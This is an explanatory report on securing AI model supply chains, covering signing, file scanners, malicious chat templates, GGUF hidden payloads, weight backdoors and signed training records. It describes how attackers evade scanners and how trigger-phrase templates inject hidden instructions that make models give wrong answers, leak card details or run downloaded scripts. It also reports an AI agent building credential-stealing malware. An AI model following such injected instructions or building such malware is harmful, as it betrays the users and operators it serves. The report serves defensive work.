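CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as possible after creating it and that users verify it as close as possible to using it. If Example Lab waits until publication to sign, an insider could alter the weights after training, and the company would sign the altered version. CoSAI suggests signing both after training and at publication. Users should verify the model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

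Larkfield both uses and publishes models. Its fine-tuned model has different weights from the base model, so Example Lab's signature does not cover the new files and Larkfield needs to sign them itself. Quantisation also changes the weights, so a signature on the original model does not cover the quantised version. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap.

CoSAI's guidance covers signed claims about integrity, provenance and other properties, such as a test score. It describes three levels of maturity. Companies can start at the lowest by signing the files. At the next level, they link each model's signature to the signatures of the models and datasets it came from. At the highest, they add signed records of training and use software to reject models that break company policy. OMS signatures currently provide the lowest level and have optional fields reserved for later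 additions.

### Signing the weights but not the files around them

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, the paper that criticised partial signing, also tested what an attacker could do with the unsigned files. The researchers left the weights alone and altered the program that prepares questions and presents answers (the "wrapper") and a settings file it reads. Together, the two files activated a hidden rule that changed the model's answers after the model had written them. An inspector would have had trouble spotting the rule from either file alone. In the experiments, the rule made harmless changes, such as adding a visible notice.

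The researchers tried this on fifteen models and tested defences most fully on five. Without a defence, the altered output appeared in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model. They also simulated partial signing, with a signature that covered the weights and packaged software but not the wrapper or settings file. The altered output still appeared in 75–82% of cases.

The signature covered neither altered file, and the hidden rule ran every time its conditions held. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* attributes the lower figures to the way each task displayed, read or filtered the output, so they are not evidence that partial signing stops about a fifth of these attacks.

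The paper argues from the design, without measuring a success rate, that signing the whole release would block the attack. This conclusion is sound if users check for the right signer. The attacker in the paper's scenario alters the files around a genuine model and republishes the bundle, and he could sign all of it under his own name. The attack also needs a secret value in the running system's settings, so the attacker would probably need some influence over how the victim deploys the model.

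Larkfield can't leave signing to its supplier, Example Lab, because Larkfield's own engineers write most of the program around the assistant, and Example Lab can't sign code it has never seen. Larkfield should put the GGUF file, server settings and wrapper in one release, then sign and verify them together.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large distributors. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. A badge in the catalogue marks the signed versions. But an undated NVIDIA security paper describes signing all models only as an eventual goal. The paper may be older than the announcement, or may include models that other companies publish in the catalogue.

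NVIDIA didn't develop every model it signed; the announcement includes Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Verifying that model's signature shows that the files match those NVIDIA published, but the user has to trust NVIDIA to have received them from Meta unaltered. The user also downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the same service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so Larkfield should save the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and reuse it.

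IBM provides Sigstore signatures for Granite models, but calls the feature experimental. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a publisher uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it with the publisher's Kaggle identity and displays a "signed" status. The case study says that OMS has been "integrated" into Kaggle, but the work it describes is an experiment, and it doesn't say how many models have been signed.

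Automatic signing would probably reach far more publishers than a separate tool, but it also makes the hub responsible for confirming the publisher's identity, signing the model and checking the signature. CoSAI claims that signing completely removes the risk of a compromised hub altering a model, which is true if the publisher signs before uploading and users check the signature themselves. In the Kaggle design, an intruder with full control of the hub could sign an altered model in the name of any hub user, and the main remaining safeguard would be the transparency log.

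Hugging Face has an older option that lets publishers sign each change to a model's files with a key they hold. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2% of models on the site used this option. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, though in April 2025 Red Hat still listed built-in support on Hugging Face as a hope. Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on any hub, so the share of signed models in late 2026 is unknown, though probably small.

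The history of PyPI, Python's package index, gives some reason to expect simpler signing tools to work better. PyPI once accepted PGP signatures, but few developers supplied them, and users couldn't verify many of those signatures. It dropped them in 2023 and, according to Sigstore, adopted signed attestations based on Sigstore in November 2024.

Signature checking lags behind signing even where publishers have adopted OMS. Kliukovkin (2026) says in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that enforcing signatures when servers download models "remains manual". NVIDIA's packaged model servers, for example, compare file checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the user. The user has to identify the right version of the model, download the model, its signature and a certificate, and then run the verification tool.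 This verifies a new copy of the model, which the user would still have to compare with the copy the server had loaded.

### Objections to relying on signatures

Signatures protect users only if they are checked, and most people won't run a separate tool whenever they download a model, so supporters of signing want other software to do it. Google proposed in 2023 that machine-learning frameworks sign models when saving them and verify them when loading them, and that hubs put badges on signed models. Sigstore's later *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces its software for checking signatures on Kubernetes, a common system for running server programs. Hashing a large model takes time, but Kliukovkin found that doing it during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time. Larkfield can solve the problem of unchecked signatures fairly easily by requiring verification before a model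 enters its registry. For someone trying a model at home, the only check may be a hub's badge, which requires trusting the hub.

Larkfield also can't tell from a valid signature whether to trust the signer. CoSAI's design leaves that decision to the user, who first chooses which identities to trust, then checks their signatures, and stops trusting any signer who makes a false claim. Larkfield uses only a few outside models, so it can keep a short list of approved signers. A researcher who tries hundreds of models from strangers would benefit much less from this approach.

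Malicious publishers can sign their models too. CoSAI's remedy of withdrawing trust comes after the harm. Signing makes it harder for these publishers to deny releasing a model, but only if the signing identity can be traced to a real person or company. An attacker who signs with a throwaway email account risks little. Larkfield therefore still needs to scan and test signed models.

Signature verification can also accept an old, unsafe version of a model. Suppose Example Lab fixes a dangerous fault in its chat template and releases a new version. An intruder with access to Larkfield's storage could put back the old version with its original signature, and verification would succeed because Example Lab did sign those files. OMS signatures contain a list of files and hashes, with no expiry date or notice of withdrawal, and nobody can delete an entry from the transparency log. Kliukovkin recommends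 also specifying the exact hash of the expected release, which would expose the substitution. Larkfield can take that hash from its registry, provided that someone updates the entry when a version becomes unsafe.

Finally, intruders can steal keys. A thief who copies a private key can sign models until the owner notices and every user stops accepting the key. Storing the key in a hardware device makes it difficult to copy, but an intruder who can send requests to the device might still sign with it. Sigstore's short-lived keys are of almost no use to a thief, so the login account becomes the target. The exposed Hugging Face tokens mentioned earlier show how carelessly people can treat account credentials. Losing an account is still better than losing a long-lived key, because the owner can discover the theft from Sigstore's log, and signing with a long-lived key leaves no such record.

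In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders put their code into SolarWinds' product while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. CoSAI mistakenly cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but better protection for the key wouldn't have helped.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider a broader objection, that tampering isn't the most urgent problem for open models and that the tools are too unstable and take too many resources to protect. They answer that signing requires few resources and that hubs can adopt it without waiting for every framework. This addresses resources and instability better than urgency. Most of the attacks on hubs that they cite involved models that were malicious from the start or used misleading names. They show mainly that replacing an honest publisher's model would be easy. The case for signing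 is strong because it requires few resources, even though there is limited evidence that such replacements are common.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the kinds of signature that most software uses today, including RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Sigstore relied for years on one elliptic-curve method. Its operators and users can now choose from a list of approved methods, according to *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) by Trail of Bits, a security company that worked on the change. All the methods Trail of Bits lists as supported are vulnerable to quantum computers. The company also wrote code for two quantum-resistant methods, ML-DSA and LMS, to show that the new design could accommodate them, but it describes adding such methods as a future step.

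OMS doesn't prescribe a signing method, so the format could carry a quantum-resistant signature, but the model-signing tool doesn't yet offer one. The documentation for version 1.1.1 describes elliptic-curve keys, and hardware devices must use one of three standard curves. securesign's *Model Transparency*, which documents a newer variant of the tool, states the same restriction.

Allowing more signature methods also creates a risk. Trail of Bits notes that some web login systems let each message specify how to check its own signature, and attackers specified "none". Larkfield should set the acceptable methods in its own configuration and reject all others.

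The lack of quantum-resistant signatures is a minor concern for a chat model that Larkfield will replace in a year or two, but it matters more for a model inside a medical device or an archive that has to be verifiable for twenty years. Since an OMS signature is a separate file, a publisher can add a stronger one later without changing the model, but should do so while users can still trust the old signature.

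## Scanning model files for malicious code and hidden content

A model file with a valid signature can still be dangerous, so its contents need to be examined too. Scanners do this automatically. They can find code that would run when a program opens the model and, in some cases, harmful instructions stored as text, but not behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights.

### How loading a model can run code

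Python programs often save objects with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. Most do routine jobs such as creating a list or filling in a value. Others import a function from a library on the computer and call it with values from the file. Models need these function calls because machine-learning libraries define their own types of object. An attacker can use the same instructions to call a function that runs commands on the computer while the model is loading, before anyone uses it.

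Safer formats exist, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold one model's files) created in the year to June 2026. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories published by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. One of the repositories containing pickle files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

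Some models come with their own Python code, usually because the standard libraries don't support their architecture. The publisher puts the code beside the weights, and an entry in the configuration file points the loading library to it. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run this code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, and turning it on means running a program written by a stranger.

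Chat templates are also programs, usually written in Jinja2, a language for assembling text with conditions and loops. The server runs the template on every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models. The program ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run any Python code on the server. The developers fixed this by restricting what templates can do.

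Safetensors removes the pickle risk by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of each, so a program can load the file without running any instructions from it. GGUF also stores data rather than instructions for rebuilding objects, but it includes the chat template.

| Part of a release | What can run | Usual protection | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Any Python function | Allow only listed functions | The list blocks some harmless models |
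| Custom Python files | A whole program | The user has to opt in | Users opt in without reading the code |
| Chat template | Template code | A restricted template engine | Hidden instructions to the model |
| Safetensors file | Nothing | – | Backdoors or data hidden in the weights |
| GGUF file | The template inside it | A restricted template engine | Hidden instructions, extra data at the end of the file, backdoors or data hidden in the weights |

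Larkfield could refuse any download that isn't in safetensors or GGUF. Its engineers would still have to check the rest of the release, because a safetensors model can come with custom Python files, and its chat template is in a separate file. Publishers may also offer the same weights in both safetensors and pickle, so an engineer could load the pickle copy by mistake.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, engineers can load it in a restricted mode that allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has done this by default since version 2.6. But many harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, a tool that compiles a separate list for each library, refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. An engineer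 who keeps getting errors like this may turn the protection off.

### How scanners look for malicious code

A scanner examines a model before anybody uses it. The simplest method, and the main one in the free scanner ModelScan, is a denylist, a list of functions that attackers are known to use. An allowlist instead lists harmless functions, and the scanner flags everything else. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines both.

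Both kinds of list classify functions by name, although many functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. Python's `getattr`, for example, retrieves an object's attribute by name. YOLO model files use it to rebuild the model, and attackers use it to reach functions they couldn't call directly. A scanner that flags `getattr` will flag every YOLO model that uses it, including harmless ones, but a scanner that ignores it may miss an attack.

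Disassembly can help tell these cases apart. A scanner translates the pickle instructions into readable steps and follows them without carrying out the risky ones. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, uses the model's own library to locate the instructions, then records how the file would use each unfamiliar function. It then uses a language model to assess whether the relevant steps look like normal loading or an attack.

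The remaining method is to run the model in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that works this way. It loads the model, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 attack patterns. Reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address triggers an alarm, but reading the file alone doesn't, because ordinary software sometimes reads sensitive files.

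### How often scanners are wrong

Ali and Case compared seven tools on 336 models that the developers of PickleBall had collected and labelled. The results show that tools can treat the same files very differently.

| Tool | Main method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist | 0 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and known flaws | 2 | 91 |
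| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 82 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Running in isolation | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Running in isolation | 37 | 0 |

DynaHug detected every malicious model only because it flagged every model. Its developers had trained it on the normal behaviour of text-generation models, so it flagged other kinds as suspicious.

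The result for Fickling is doubtful. Ali and Case report that it missed 82 of 84 malicious files, but when Qin and colleagues ran it on 83 of the same files, it missed one. Different versions or settings could explain the difference. Both teams found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, so in its default form it is little help in deciding what to download.

ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look. Both teams concluded that one of the 84 models labelled malicious was harmless. Another 23 ran but did nothing that meets ModelShield's definition of harmful, such as printing a message, probably because researchers had made them as demonstrations. Four were broken. The remaining nine are the most worrying. Four of them targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux, and five needed software that wasn't installed. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case installed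 the missing software. An attacker could exploit this weakness with code that stays inactive unless it finds a particular program, date or input.

In Qin and colleagues' own test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven out of 959 harmless ones. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model that judges the files. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, but made no errors with one of Google's small models. A malicious file could also contain text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted such text in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

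False alarms are a bigger problem on a real hub, where almost every model is harmless. Ali and Case ran four list-based scanners on 10,000 recent uploads. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, but manual inspection found only eight to be malicious. Someone checking these alerts would have examined about 70 harmless models for every malicious one, and would probably stop reading the alerts carefully over time. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

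Hugging Face's labels can flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that the site had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which the site did not mark malicious test files in a format called Skops as unsafe.

None of the site's scanners supported that format, yet the site labelled the files "safe". Larkfield should confirm that a scanner supports a file's format before relying on a clean result.

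### Why scanners miss malicious models

Most known scanner failures have one of three causes. An attacker can replace a function on the denylist with a less familiar one that has the same effect. He can package the model in a way that the loading library can load but the scanner can't parse, so the scanner never reaches the malicious part. Or he can misuse features that legitimate models also need, which a scanner can't flag without raising constant false alarms.

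Ali and Case tested 29 published variations on these techniques. ModelShield detected all 29, ModelAudit 19, Fickling 18, PickleScan 14 and ModelScan 9. The test suited ModelShield because Ali and Case made sure most of the samples did something visible when run. The results still support their main argument that disguising a file changes its appearance more than its behaviour.

Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelAudit detected 38 of these, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. ModelShield's score of 41 is little evidence of its accuracy, because it was the tool used to find them. Nineteen of the 41 did nothing harmful until somebody ran the model, so a scanner that monitored only the loading step would have missed them.

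One of the 41 would have given an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It stayed on the site for three days and had 108 downloads before ModelShield flagged it, and none of the site's scanners had detected it. The page described a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10 kilobytes. Larkfield could catch crude fakes like this by comparing each file's size with the size its configuration implies.

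Running a model takes much longer than reading its files. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, a hub with 3.27 million models would need about 23 copies to scan them all in a month. A large company could afford this, but Ali and Case limited their scan to files of up to 5 gigabytes, which many language models exceed.

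### Custom code and a check in the wrong place

Flaws in a library can let custom code bypass the setting that controls it. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published three serious flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, which has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so any code the check had missed could run without the user's permission.

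In one case, the check and the loader looked for code in different ways, so a file with a certain name escaped the check. In another, the library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the model in the next. Someone who changed the repository in the 0.3 seconds between the two requests could add code after the check had passed. This attack is more practical than it sounds, because an attacker could make the change repeatedly in a popular model's repository and catch some users by chance.

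Version 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 1 May, fixes the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Larkfield should install the update and also reject any model release that contains Python files unless an engineer has reviewed them. This rule wouldn't depend on the library's check.

An attack in November 2026 combined all three ways of running code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises what JFrog's security researchers found. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. It contained custom Python files, two malicious pickle files and a chat template written to escape its restrictions. The code was meant to steal passwords and access keys from servers that loaded the model.

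JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's machine and published its keys, database password and task list. JFrog identified the agent from this data but did not identify the person directing it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

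Default settings would have stopped most of this attack. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files, Hugging Face's transformers library restricts templates, and the Python files run only if the user allows custom code. But five hours after the first upload, the same account published a second model that contained only code, with no weights for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The agent's mistake made this campaign easy to investigate, but a more careful operator could repeat it under another name.

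### Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker can make a chat template add instructions that the user never sees. This can do harm even if the template runs no code outside its restricted engine. The model usually follows the instructions because they appear in the part of the prompt reserved for whoever runs the service.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 open-weight models from seven families. They edited each template to add a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers whenever the user's question contained a certain phrase, such as "please answer precisely". They asked 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no phrase, and it barely changed when they only altered the template or only added the phrase. It fell to 15% when they did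 both.

The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the original template correctly answered a priest, but with the altered template and the phrase, it answered a doctor. The attack worked about equally well in four popular programs for running models, because all four run the template before passing text to the model.

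Agents that can act on a computer are at greater risk. Fogel and colleagues gave an online shopping agent an altered template. In all four trials that reached the payment page, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials on other tasks, it sent nothing. Common defences against hidden instructions in web pages and emails didn't reliably help, because the template adds its text elsewhere. One defence reduced the attack's success on a benchmark, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

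Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and a completed security scan of one of them raised no warning. The site's scanners look for viruses and unsafe code, not for a few extra lines of ordinary template logic. When the researchers reported the problem, neither Hugging Face nor the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, committed to a fix.

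Larkfield's engineers can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. They suggest looking instead for templates that search the user's message for particular words and then add instructions. An attacker who knew about this rule could disguise the words.

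A list of approved templates might be more practical than they suggest. They counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 different chat templates. At ten minutes per template, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks. A hub could then hash the template in each new upload and send only unfamiliar ones to a reviewer. Larkfield would have less to review, because it needs only one approved template for each model it runs. It can sign that template with the rest of the release and tell the server to use it instead of the one inside a downloaded file.

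### The Malspark scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Its report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), identifies five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories contained GGUF files and held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Malspark also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

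The five repositories came from two accounts. One, timdedid, published three models whose templates checked the user's message for the words "What is". If the words appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

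The other account, Mir2k, used both the template and a second hiding place. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position and size of each tensor (an array of weights). Programs that run the model read only those positions and ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k put a Windows program there that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and give an attacker remote control. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program. The user had to run this command, because loading the file did not start the program.

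Safetensors files can't hide data in this way because the loader adds up the sizes of the tensors and rejects any file they don't fill exactly. A GGUF scanner can make the same comparison from the table and the total file size, without reading the weights. An attacker can still hide data among the weights in either format. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's numbers. The hidden data has no effect until another program extracts it, and quantising the model would probably destroy it.

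Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and added the malicious instructions on 26 November, the day of the scan. A template check on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. The hidden program was already there, but antivirus software raised no alert. One reason may be that Hugging Face scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes for viruses (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). One of Mir2k's models has nine billion parameters, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

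Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, Cornelißen found one of the files still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, by matching its SHA-256 hash to the one Malspark had published. Larkfield could look for the published hashes when it scans its own storage.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The report's title describes these as "2400+ victims", but its text states that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of infected computers is unknown, because one person may have downloaded several files and many people who downloaded them will never have run the command.

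Malspark flagged five repositories out of 226,310, or about one in 45,000, which suggests that templates and trailing data were rarely used for attacks its checks could detect. The scan could still have missed other malicious models on the site. Ali and Case, who looked mainly at other formats and at code that runs, found 41 among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. The scan also missed anything the site had already removed, including the 13 repositories from JFrog's report, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. Attackers could have disguised other templates, as Fogel and colleagues describe, and neither check would find a backdoor in the weights.

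Malspark has released its scanner, gguf-radar, which can also rebuild a GGUF file to remove the extra data without changing the weights. Larkfield would need to record and sign the rebuilt file as a new artefact. The scanner was two days old when Cornelißen wrote about it, and he had not tested it. He recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker who poisons the training data, or fine-tunes a model and republishes it, can put a backdoor in the weights. The resulting safetensors file is valid and contains no instructions to disassemble, no text to read and no extra data, only slightly altered numbers. Running the model in isolation doesn't reveal the backdoor either, unless the scanner happens to use the trigger and can recognise the harmful answer.

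Guessing the trigger is impractical without some clue. If it consists of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 32 years. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary tests of ability don't reveal much either.

Defenders therefore look for indirect signs, and each approach depends on an assumption:

| Approach | What the defender does | What has to be true |
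|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger | Search for a short input that makes many answers change in the same way | The trigger is short, and the defender can recognise the harmful behaviour |
| Examine internal activity | Look for unusual patterns in the model's calculations as it reads different inputs | The defender has the weights and some inputs that produce the pattern |
| Compare with a clean model | Look for differences in weights or answers | A trustworthy earlier version exists, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't hide the difference |

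Larkfield can compare the base model with its own fine-tuned version because it has both. If the fine-tuned model behaves strangely on some input and the base model doesn't, the fault probably came from Larkfield's data or training. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the base model, since both versions may share it.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. If an attacker builds a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a valid digital signature made with his private key, nobody else can trigger the backdoor, however many inputs they try. Testers therefore cannot distinguish the model from a clean one.

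This argument assumes that the signature method is secure and that the tester can only query the model. Someone with the weights might find the part of the network that checks the signature, though nobody has a dependable way to read a large model in that much detail. The attacker would also have to build the check into the network, which is much harder than adding poisoned pages to a dataset. Backdoors learned from poisoned data are not guaranteed to stay hidden in this way, and a tester who guesses well about the trigger can sometimes find them.

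Larkfield can't rule out a backdoor in a base model it didn't train, but it can limit the damage a backdoor could do. A chat assistant that can only answer questions might give a customer bad advice, but one that can also approve claims or read other customers' files could do far more harm if somebody typed the phrase that triggers the backdoor. Larkfield should therefore have separate software check those actions, regardless of the model's output.

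## Signed records of how a model was trained

A training record is an attestation that links a model's finished files to the data, code and settings used to produce them. It is meant to be much harder to falsify than the lineage entries in Larkfield's registry. Google (2023) proposed adapting the build records of ordinary software for this purpose. Google Cloud notes that this is difficult because training often consists of small improvised steps that nobody records in a central configuration.

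### A record of Larkfield's fine-tuning run

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the outer part of the usual format, which identifies the subject and the type of claim. For the claim itself, SLSA has a provenance format. Larkfield's record for version 7 of its chat model could look like this, with shortened hashes and with plain names in place of the web addresses that identify each format:

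```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "customer-chat-7", "digest": { "sha256": "d2f6..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "larkfield-fine-tune-v3",
      "externalParameters": {
        "config": "chat.yaml",
        "baseModel": "example-lab/base-8b",
        "datasets": "web-pages-4, letters-2"
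      },
      "internalParameters": { "gpuCount": "8" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "base-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "71ac..." } },
        { "name": "web-pages-4", "digest": { "sha256": "c07a..." } },
        { "name": "letters-2", "digest": { "sha256": "e418..." } },
        { "name": "training-code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "8be0..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
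      "builder": { "id": "larkfield-training-service" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-0412",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-14T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-14T19:40:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the output, here a root hash computed from the manifest of the fine-tuned model's files. The resolved dependencies are the inputs. The learning rate and similar settings are in chat.yaml, which Larkfield keeps with the training code, so the code's commit identifier covers them too. An envelope around the record, not shown, holds the training service's signature.

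The fields need different amounts of checking. The engineer chooses the external parameters, which SLSA treats as untrusted, so Larkfield's registry should compare them with expected values and reject any unrecognised field. The training service sets the internal parameters, and anyone who trusts the service can skip checking them. The builder's name identifies everything the reader has to trust, including the hardware and the people who run the service. Readers should also decide in advance which signers to accept for each builder. Otherwise an engineer could sign a record with her own key and name the training service as the builder.

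SLSA's rule for listing dependencies suits software better than model training. At its highest level, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a "best effort" list of dependencies. Datasets count as dependencies, so if Larkfield's training code downloaded an extra dataset halfway through the run, the record could omit it and still meet the standard. Larkfield can prevent this by cutting the training job off from the network and giving it only files that the service has already hashed.

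Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a long run saves so that it can restart after a crash, are another easily forgotten input. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the OMS signing standard, describes interns who sabotaged a colleague's training job by tampering with a checkpoint from which the job then restarted. A training service should hash each checkpoint when saving it and verify the hash before loading it.

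An artefact can have several hashes, each computed by a different method, and under in-toto's rules a match on any one of them is enough. If Larkfield listed an MD5 hash beside the SHA-256 one, and the checking program accepted either, the record would be no safer than one with MD5 alone.

### What each SLSA level adds

SLSA's *Build* grades build records from Level 0, which has no requirements, to Level 3. The table applies the levels to fine-tuning at Larkfield.

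| Level | Requirement | At Larkfield | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists | The training script writes a file listing its inputs | Anyone can forge the file |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | Engineers submit jobs to a shared training service | Training code may reach the signing key or interfere with another run |
| 3 | The service also isolates runs and keeps the key away from the training code | The service signs from a separate machine | The service's operators lie, or an authorised engineer trains on bad data |

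SLSA describes Level 1 records as "trivial to bypass or forge", but they still catch mistakes, such as a model trained from code that nobody committed. At Level 2, forging a record takes a deliberate attack. The attack may be easy, but having to make it is enough to deter an employee who could lose her job over it. Level 3 would have made sabotage like the interns' much harder, because it requires that one run be unable to influence another.

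A level describes a single build. If Larkfield's fine-tuning run meets Level 3, Ashby has good evidence of what happened in that run but no evidence about how Example Lab trained the base model.

### AIBoMGen: a service that watches the training

*AIBoMGen* describes a system in which the training platform, rather than the engineer, keeps a record of every job, and engineers cannot opt out. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings through a web interface, and a scheduler passes the job to a worker. The worker downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container, using a workflow that the platform's operators wrote. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record, and produces and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format.

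Anyone with the platform's public key can check the result. The interface can verify the bill of materials and the record behind it, compare a single file with its recorded hash, or recheck everything in storage.

The paper's threat analysis reasons through five kinds of attack:

| Threat | Main protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | Checks on the dataset's structure, restricted loading of models | Poisoned data in a valid format, code hidden in an uploaded model |
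| Interference with the run | Read-only containers with few privileges | Escape from the container, flaws in the interface |
| Changes to finished files | Hashes, signatures, storage that only the platform can write to | Theft of the signing key |
| Stolen access | Login through Microsoft's Azure | A compromised login, with no alerts for suspicious activity |
| Unknown flaws in the platform | Regular scans for known vulnerabilities | Everything the scans miss |

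The most awkward gap is in the first row. The design depends on keeping users' code out, but users upload the starting model, and some Keras model files (the format the platform accepts) can contain code. The platform loads them in a safe mode, but *AIBoMGen* leaves open whether current versions of TensorFlow, the platform's training library, still let such code through, and suggests moving to safetensors if they do. The worker that runs the training also signs the record, so code that escaped its container might reach the signing key, which SLSA Level 3 is meant to prevent.

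The measured overhead is small. With five passes over the data, training took an average of 13.1 seconds and producing the record took 0.39 seconds, or 2.9% of the total. With 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and producing the record took 0.38 seconds, or 0.17%. The time to produce the record barely changed because extra passes don't add files to hash.

That experiment, on one computer with a consumer graphics card, doesn't show how much time the record would add for a large model, since hashing time grows with the size of the files. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 16 gigabytes of an eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight would take 16 seconds, and hashing a terabyte of data would take about 17 minutes. Either would add little to a fine-tuning run that lasts most of a day.

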